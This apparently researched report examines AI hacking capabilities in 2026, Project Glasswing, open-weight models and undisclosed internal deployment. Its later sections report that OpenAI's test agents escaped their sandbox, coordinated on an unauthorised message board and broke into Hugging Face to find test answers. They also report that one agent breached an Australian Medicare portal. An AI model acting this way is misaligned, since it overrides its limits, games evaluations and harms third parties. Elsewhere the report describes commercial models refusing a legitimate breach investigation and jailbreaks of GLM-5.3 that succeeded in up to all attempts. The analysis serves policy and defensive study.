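Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

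The public learned that the model existed and roughly how good it was. Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The maintainers of each affected program received details of its flaws, which stayed secret until they were fixed. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so it could later prove what it had known in April.

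Anthropic described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

The model's hacking skill came with a better understanding of code and more ability to work alone, although Anthropic hadn't trained it to hack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company worried most that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks as well as find them. Anthropic also thought that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

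On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October the company moved the partners into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

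### How new was the ability?

Withholding the model made sense only if attackers couldn't already do the same things. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits for flaws it has been told about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

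The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is a fair test because other AI tools had already searched it. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

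Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at developing exploits, but that some of the surge in discovered flaws could have come from the money spent looking for them. The model's advantage in finding flaws may have been mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws were serious. In that case, Glasswing would still have been useful, but attackers with older models could have found many of the same flaws. The restriction mostly denied them a cheap way to turn those flaws into attacks.

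### Ten thousand flaws and 75 patches

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

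Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. There the work slowed down sharply once people had to get involved:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, of those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and still rated serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 175 unchecked | 530 |
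| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the reported flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons why the figure was not higher: most reports were still within the normal 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Repairs were easier for firms fixing their own code, and business customers used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

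If suspected flaws keep proving serious at the same rate, almost 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. Even if all 530 reports went out in the 45 days after the launch, reporting the remaining serious flaws at that speed would take until March 2027. Anthropic planned to speed up, so it should finish sooner, but finding flaws was clearly no longer the slow part.

The count of 75 patches is now a poor guide, because it dates from only six weeks after the launch. Public records of disclosed flaws cover a longer period. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent higher in April than in an average month of 2025, and 262 per cent higher in May. Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, tracked disclosures until the autumn at 13 firms with access, and estimates that access added roughly 470 a month, or about 2,800 in six months.

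That is far below 10,000, but unfixed flaws don't account for the whole difference. The 10,000 came from about 50 organisations, and a company that fixes a flaw in its own online service may never publish a record of it. Mosk still suspects the firms have found many flaws they haven't yet fixed.

### Firms with the model and firms without it

The 13 firms with access in Mosk's study are the launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from using any of its models. Mosk compared how fast disclosures grew in the two groups between October 2025 and September 2026. In an invented example, firms with access go from disclosing 29 flaws a month to 70, a factor of 2.4, while the Chinese firms go from 100 to 110, a factor of 1.1. Dividing 2.4 by 1.1 gives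 2.2, the estimated effect of access.

The real estimate is about the same size, with access raising disclosures by about 120 per cent, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Repeating the calculation with a made-up launch date one year earlier shows no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were diverging anyway.

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and Chinese law restricts what they may disclose, so Mosk also used 26 large firms from other countries. Against these firms, the estimate falls to about 40 per cent, but the comparison ends in May because some of them may have joined in June. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in April and May, at about 27 and 68 per cent, so the lower figure may reflect the shorter period more than the different firms.

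The increase doesn't appear to come from minor flaws or old reports. The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times, and the increase included subtle errors that no automatic test can confirm. Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas it should have risen if firms had been clearing out old reports.

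However, Anthropic chose firms that were already good at security, and it paid for their use of the model as well as giving them access. Mosk's method can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of sudden funding for a huge search. The Chinese firms also had domestic AI tools, so the study measures how much the programme added to what was already available.

Glasswing also affected researchers outside it. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers and outside teams, many of whom work for bug bounties. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Because they moved to other software instead of stopping, some of the benefit probably spread to firms without access.

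The effect per person was small, about one fewer flaw every two years for those who had mostly searched the partners' code. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. The partners did not run short of outside help, because newcomers sent in so many reports that the total from outsiders roughly tripled.

### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share that were zero-days fell by about 70 per cent. These figures suggest that defenders with the model had overtaken the attackers.

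The raw counts are less encouraging. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws exploited can fall simply because firms disclose more of them. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4 per cent. If firms then disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, it falls to 0.6 per cent. Mosk calls this dilution and treats the fall in the share as suggestive.

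If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually drop. It hadn't by the autumn, but six months may be too short. By April, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer. The partners also have only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners but not a moderate change in either direction.

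The comparison with Chinese firms is also fragile here. It includes only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 in the partners' products. Investigators also typically notice attacks on Chinese products 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for the partners. The other large firms are a better match on this point, and relative to them, the partners' zero-day share fell by about 60 per cent.

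The study shows more clearly that the surge in disclosures didn't produce a matching rise in attacks. The number of partners' flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds relative to the other large firms, but attackers mostly didn't exploit the new ones. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited time and picking the most profitable flaws. That may change if AI does more of their work. Also, most of the flaws in the study had been public for a while before attackers could download a comparable model.

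### How long the head start lasted

Before that model appeared, the best estimate of the gap came from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It compared open-weight models with closed ones on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. Two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that these gaps didn't predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which had been an unusually large jump.

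On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had deliberately trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners a two-week head start of its own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. If the weights came out on 28 August, that was 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

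How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its results beside those of Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic had launched in June:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

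GLM-5.3 was much closer to the older Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's own comparison. Mosk gives Mythos Preview a score of 57.2 on ExploitBench, which looks almost level with GLM-5.3 but probably came from a different set-up. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview, yet Mythos 5's score of 78 is far above 57.2.

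Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's combined index instead. A lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, slightly behind Mythos Preview. So Mythos Preview's head start over open models was at least four and a half months, and longer for the hardest attacks.

Defenders had a shorter head start over anyone who could use other tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits and refused many dangerous requests, but it was available to the public. Intelligence agencies may also have had good tools of their own.

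Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same tricks all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the difference. Users can also train the refusals out of a downloaded model, after which they no longer need tricks.

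Whether the 143-day head start was long enough depends on when maintainers heard about each flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and organisations in Verizon's survey took a median of 43 days to install fixes, for a total of 57 days. A flaw that Anthropic reported by 2 July would have been fixed on a typical system by 28 August, when the head start ended. A flaw reported on 1 August would have left that system exposed for about 30 more days if an attacker also found it. Anthropic almost certainly still had serious flaws to report in July, so the head start ended before typical systems had fixes for all of them.

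### The attacks of October

In October serious flaws became public so quickly that people began to call the month "Black October". The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, according to Palmer's *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* (2026). Together they let an attacker take over a web server without a password. News of them leaked before a fix was ready. PHP's developers then scheduled emergency patches (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

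| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Security firms see the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 | PHP's developers release patches, and mass attempts begin soon afterwards |
| 25 | An attacker takes over 25 servers |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to four days before the fix. Many governments and news organisations took their websites offline on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this was a precaution and that the outages don't show how many sites attackers broke into.

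Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, thought leading AI models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack. Defenders also used AI to test the patches.

The 25 October attack is the best documented. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Dream recovered the attacker's files. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls on the internet. About 5,000 responded to a scan, and the attacker chose 240 of those, in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. An automated program then took over 25, including three in a network linked to the US government. Dream suspects a connection to China.

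Dream thought AI had helped write the attacker's nearly 40 scripts. The attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a hacking program that used DeepSeek and Kimi, two families of Chinese models. The published findings don't mention GLM-5.3 or show which model did which part of the work. Keeping open models off the internet might not have stopped someone who could also use a closed one.

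It is hard to say how much of the autumn's trouble came from open models. Some of the increase began earlier. From January to August, Google's count of newly disclosed flaws under attack was already about two thirds above the 2025 rate. Dream had also linked an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Many of the October headlines were about flaws that researchers had found and reported, which is partly what we would expect to see if defenders were searching successfully.

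On the other hand, GLM-5.3 can do serious damage, as Ament and colleagues showed when it attacked six versions of Firefox. Criminals who run a model on their own computers also leave no records with an AI company, so investigators will tend to miss them. Open models probably contributed to the wave, but nobody has shown that they caused most of it.

### Would an open release in April have been survivable?

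Anthropic justifies the restriction by arguing that defenders found more than 10,000 serious flaws before people with bad intentions had a comparable model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the restriction mattered that much. In April, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, that limiting open models could weaken security. In early October he went further, writing that if Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of a disaster.

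In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after Black October, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the argument but is now "nervous about it". He isn't sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of emergency repairs. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit, for instance, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

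Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds a reason not to restrict models in advance. Criminal hacking does visible damage, so governments and companies can respond as it happens. This reasoning works for ordinary fraud and theft, which happen steadily, but it is less reassuring about an attack on a power grid or spying that victims don't notice for years.

Lambert's evidence doesn't fully answer the question about April. Defenders had 143 days before people could download GLM-5.3 and fixed thousands of flaws in that time, so a calm September could mean that the head start worked. A month is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool. But the evidence for Anthropic's side is also incomplete, because the number of exploited flaws at the partner firms did not fall.

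In Echo's test of three models, a flaw found by one model had about a 30 per cent chance of being found by another. As a rough estimate, if attackers with an open version of Mythos had found 30 per cent of the 10,000 flaws, they would have had 3,000. If they had exploited 1.4 per cent of those, the usual share at the partner firms, they would have attacked about 42 more flaws. Google counted 141 flaws under attack in the first eight months of 2026.

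By this estimate, Lambert is right that an open release would have made things worse without causing a collapse. But the estimate could easily be too low, because the 1.4 per cent describes attackers who mostly worked without such a model, and these flaws would have been unpatched and in the world's most widely used software. A head start that prevented even a few such attacks was probably worth having, since most people went without the model for only a few months.

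### The firms and countries left out

Defenders who weren't invited were worse off. Chinese and Russian companies could never join, and Mosk found no rise in Chinese disclosures like the one among the partners. Mosk thinks the restriction works like an export control set by a private company. If developers keep releasing models this way, a country's security will depend partly on whether American firms will sell to it.

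This can also hurt people elsewhere. Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, which make routers, are among the Chinese firms with the most disclosed flaws. Criminals take over large numbers of routers and use them together to attack others, so a router whose maker never checked it with a good AI model is a danger to other people as well as its owner.

The exclusion can also be defended. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so the ministry would have learned about many of the flaws the model found before users had a fix. A firm with the model could also use it to search for flaws in other companies' software. Anthropic had barred these firms before Mythos Preview existed, so it did not weigh these risks against the benefits.

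Companies in friendly countries also had reason to complain. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. In June about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, at most about one in 500 of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and people that Anthropic itself thought would need such tools.

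Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give ordinary defenders the same abilities as attackers. Safeguards that block attackers can also block people responding to an attack. In the summer, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because the leading American models refused to help, according to Axios.

Those with access could lose it. In June the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, offline. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert Alex Stamos discusses a letter he helped organise against the order. The letter argued that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Defenders who had planned their work around a restricted model had no replacement of the same quality,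 whereas nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

### Did the announcement speed up rivals?

Bostrom and his colleagues worried that openness about capabilities would make developers race harder. Z.ai's behaviour fits that worry. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks and published its scores next to those of Mythos 5. Its previous model scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in June, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 in August, although different testers produced the two numbers. Anthropic had shown that such a model was possible and that the whole industry would pay attention.

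But rivals were already close. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in the 16 days after the announcement. The gap AISI measured between open and closed models had narrowed before Z.ai had much time to react, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an American government evaluation, put that model only four months behind on hacking. Since Anthropic got the ability without aiming for it, other companies would probably have got it too as their models improved at programming. The announcement may have brought GLM-5.3 forward by weeks or a few months, but no public evidence about Z.ai's decisions settles whether it did.

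The announcement also alerted defenders who never got the model. Within about a week, the chair of the US Federal Reserve cautioned the heads of the largest American banks, and the Bank of England was testing the risks to the financial system. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to prepare, which Uren (2026) took as an admission that governments could no longer keep these capabilities away from attackers. Organisations could respond to such warnings without knowing about any particular flaw, by installing updates faster and requiring more than a password to log in.

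Keeping the model's existence secret would have been hard anyway. About 50 organisations were using it, and by June the largest of them were disclosing four times as many flaws as they had the year before.

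## AI systems used inside companies before the public knows of them

The public heard about Mythos Preview in April 2026, though few people could use it. Developers also run models that outsiders have never heard of. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, for example to write code, do research or measure what the model can do. Internal deployment is the closest thing in AI to a clandestine weapons programme, because outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.

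### How long outsiders wait

The public learns what an internal model can do only after some time, and usually waits longer to use it. The first delay matters more for this question because defenders can start preparing once they know about a capability. Developers rarely say when they began using a model, so the dates in the second column are rough.

| System | In use inside the company | Public learned of it | Release |
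|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AlphaEvolve | By spring 2024 | May 2025 | None at the time |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Several months away |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | By early 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Selected defenders only |
| OpenAI's research prototype | From May 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Never planned |
| The Claude model behind the lattice papers | By 16 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | None yet |

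AlphaEvolve, a system in which AI models write and improve programs, had the longest delay. When Google announced it, the company had already been using one of the system's inventions, a rule for sharing out work in data centres, for more than a year. OpenAI's mathematics model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The prototype's training began on 7 May 2026, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison compiled from an OpenAI video, and outsiders heard about it 75 days later.

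These examples aren't a fair sample, because companies tend to reveal an unreleased model when it has done something impressive or caused trouble. The public may never hear about an ordinary one. Announcing a research result also gives only a narrow warning. Mathematicians can see from a model's proof what is coming in their field, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether the same model could break into its network.

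### Why hidden progress could matter

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the governance of internal deployment a "critical blind spot". Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users, starts from the prediction that developers will use their most advanced systems inside their own companies first. One of the most valuable uses is AI research. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which can then help build the one after.

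Progress could therefore speed up without any new product for outsiders to examine. Governments that judge AI by what is on sale would be looking at old models, which would fall further behind the best internal ones. If AI made a company's research three times as fast, three months of silence would hide as much progress as nine months used to. Apollo worries that a company could lose control of a system that is helping to design its successors, or gain great power before anyone outside noticed.

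Release is also too late to start checking for danger. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI models, compares the usual safety tests with crash tests for cars. Such tests make sense when the main risk is to the customer. But before an AI model goes on sale, thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, and it can do damage on its own.

When METR and Apollo published these arguments, they were mostly predictions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal models attacked outside organisations.

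### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models attack software. It had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and was running them as agents, which work through a task on their own. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet, but they got onto it and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might have the answers to the test.

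Most of the attack came from the prototype, which only a small number of OpenAI staff used. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest of the attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which OpenAI also sells to the public with its safeguards on. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

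| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board, and some were reaching the internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents were behaving suspiciously on the internal network |
| 6 July | JFrog, a software maker | Its program had a flaw, which the agents had used |
| 13 to 15 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in |
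| 16 July | The public | Somebody's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |

Hugging Face had no warning of this particular attack, but it knew that such attacks were likely. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in as something the industry had been predicting. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend, so Hugging Face's lead time was negative by two to four days. That delay is much shorter than the average of 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras found for zero-day attacks, though 700 agents are presumably easier to detect than a careful human intruder.

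Hugging Face used AI both to detect a break-in and to investigate it. A language model that sorts security alerts picked out the signs of the break-in. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had touched, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to do the investigation because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This also kept its stolen passwords and the attack data from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

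OpenAI had a programme that gave trusted defenders fuller access to its models, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. Restricted access works badly if the people choosing the defenders can't predict who will need it. In this case, an open model several months behind the best ones was good enough.

### Secrecy or poor containment?

OpenAI told the public quickly once it understood what had happened. Its alarm went off on 19 July, it told Hugging Face on the 20th, and it published a first account on the 21st (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the case.

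Before that, OpenAI had missed several signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June the company's on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the managers responsible for such incidents still didn't know that the message board existed. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

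OpenAI had badly underestimated its own model, and for most of this period it didn't know there was a danger to disclose. Publishing everything its managers knew on 1 July would probably not have saved Hugging Face.

Announcing the prototype in May wouldn't have helped much. Hugging Face would have learned that another model was good at hacking, only weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed parts of the attack, so some of the danger came from a model that wasn't secret. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment, the prototype could have remained secret without harming Hugging Face. The break-in is mainly evidence of poor containment and monitoring.

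A more specific warning might have helped. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts during training. OpenAI found no connection between this and the July attack, but if it had noticed the May activity and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have looked for other exposed accounts. A developer can send that kind of warning only if it watches its internal models closely enough to know what they are doing.

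Not knowing who was responsible did less harm. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its part in the attack. For about a week, the investigators had to consider criminals and foreign spies as suspects, though neither were involved.

The public record also depends heavily on OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but they covered only the week that OpenAI defined as the incident. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were more alarmed by the limits of the investigation than by its findings. They also thought that governments, the public and the AI companies were unprepared. If the company with the most information was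 unprepared too, lack of disclosure can't fully explain why the others were.

### The Medicare portal

Secrecy played a larger part in Australia. Early on 19 June, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

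Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back through billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address for public tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the prime minister told the public on 23 September, New York time.

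OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the agency. Its monitoring apparently missed the breach for up to 54 of those days, and the company then kept the breach secret from the agency for at least 29. The government took another two weeks to tell the public.

The agent did little damage. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, as calling the impact "relatively minor" because the files held combined statistics and no individual's medical data. The 29 days were still dangerous because anyone could have used the portal's flaw without a password, and only people at OpenAI knew about it. Services Australia began repairs within days of reading the email, so if OpenAI had written on 12 August, the portal would probably have been exposed for about a month less.

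The Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about Hugging Face five weeks after the Medicare breach. When the agency warned Australian organisations about OpenAI's agents, neither it nor OpenAI knew that one of those agents had already broken into a government system.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government for being slow, even after the warning, to consider what the incident meant beyond one faulty portal. Officials had good procedures for ordinary hacking, but they were slow because they weren't sure whether this case was new.

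OpenAI also kept quiet about a swarm of its agents taking over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed the attack only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. It isn't clear that any of them knew before July, so an announcement might have come too late for Hugging Face, but other website owners would have learned what to look for.

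After the Reuters story, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such events, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 September, OpenAI reported six more incidents, all involving unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of such cases across the major AI companies and wants developers to keep records of them and let independent researchers review the worst.

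### Are outsiders really in the dark?

One reply to Apollo is that governments already see the important models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found it could sustain long, complicated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that in late July OpenAI was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model. According to Robert Wiblin, METR has also studied newly trained models inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic with the companies' help.

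Government checks before release weaken the claim that outsiders know nothing, but they can miss a model that nobody plans to release, such as the prototype. METR's work shows that outsiders can examine internal models without requiring the company to publish anything, but only while the company agrees. These examinations help a website owner or a foreign government only if somebody shares the results with them. Australia, a close ally of the United States with its own AI safety institute, still learned about the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox.

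Developers can also argue that early disclosure would help their rivals and, as in Bostrom's model of an AI race, make them take more risks. OpenAI reported that it trained the prototype for persistence and teamwork and that the resulting model was very good at hacking, which is a useful hint for another laboratory. But companies readily announce their unreleased models' successes in mathematics, so they don't always consider such hints too dangerous to publish. The argument is also weaker for private reports to governments, which rivals would see only if they leaked, and for incident notices. For example, OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the hole in its portal without revealing how it had trained the agent.

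The last reply is that a delay of two or three months hardly matters. By July, defenders already had plenty of general reasons to install updates faster and watch their networks more closely, so one more announcement would probably have changed few plans.

Two months of silence can still take up a large part of the time defenders have. Attackers could download a model close to Mythos Preview 143 days after Anthropic announced it. If they could match OpenAI's prototype 143 days after its training began, the 75 days of silence would leave defenders 68 days. Patching a serious flaw and installing the fix typically takes about 57 days, so defenders would have to find almost all the flaws in the first 11 days.

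That calculation assumes that the danger starts when attackers get a similar model. If the attackers are the developer's own agents, *a* is the day they escape, and outsiders may have no lead time. A short delay in disclosure then matters a great deal if the developer knows of a specific vulnerability that someone else could fix, but much less if it could announce only that it has another powerful model.

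## Rules and proposals for disclosing AI capabilities

People who debate whether AI companies should be "open" can mean anything from privately warning someone about one faulty portal to releasing a model's weights. Some of these disclosures help defenders far more than others.

### What a developer can disclose

| What | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | A reason to speed up general precautions | A reason to try the same thing |
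| Test results | Show how urgent the precautions are | Show which model is worth stealing or copying |
| The flaws a model finds | Essential to whoever writes the fix | Very useful until users install the fix |
| Defensive tools, such as code scanners | Useful to anyone with software to protect | Can search other people's software |
| Access through the developer's service | Lets them search their own systems | The same, unless the developer notices and stops them |
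| Weights | Let them work in private, and nobody can cut them off | The same, without safeguards or monitoring |
| Training methods | Little immediate use | Little use to most criminals, a lot to a rival laboratory or a state |

These judgements are rough, but they show why a single disclosure rule wouldn't suit every item on the list. A recipe for training a model doesn't help a hospital defend itself, but it can help a rival catch up sooner. A software maker needs every detail of a flaw in its product, but most other people can wait for those details until the fix is out.

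Anthropic made each decision about Mythos Preview separately, so someone could object to how it chose its partners and still accept its decision to keep the weights private.

The developer also has to choose when to disclose the capability. It can do so when tests during training first show the capability, when its staff start using the model, on the day of release, or once a fix is in place. Some disclosures can't be reversed. A company can close a user's account, but as AISI points out, it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded or monitor what they do with them. A developer who isn't sure how dangerous a model is therefore has good reason to give users access first and decide later whether to release the weights.

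### GPT-2 and the suspicion of marketing

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early public attempt to disclose a model in steps. The company released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study possible misuse and built software to detect text the model had written. In November, it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

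That result doesn't show whether the policy worked. The delay may have prevented misuse, the danger may have been small from the start, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing. The last part of the delay probably achieved little, because the two students at Brown University published their own version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, and no obvious harm followed.

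Critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, but a warning can help sales and still be true, so it's more useful to ask whether outsiders can check it and act on it. The GPT-2 warning was hard to act on, because ordinary readers could do little to prepare for fake text. The Mythos Preview warning was easier both to check and to act on, because maintainers could confirm the flaws and fix them.

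### Structured access

After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't release the weights of another large language model until August 2025. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through an online service.

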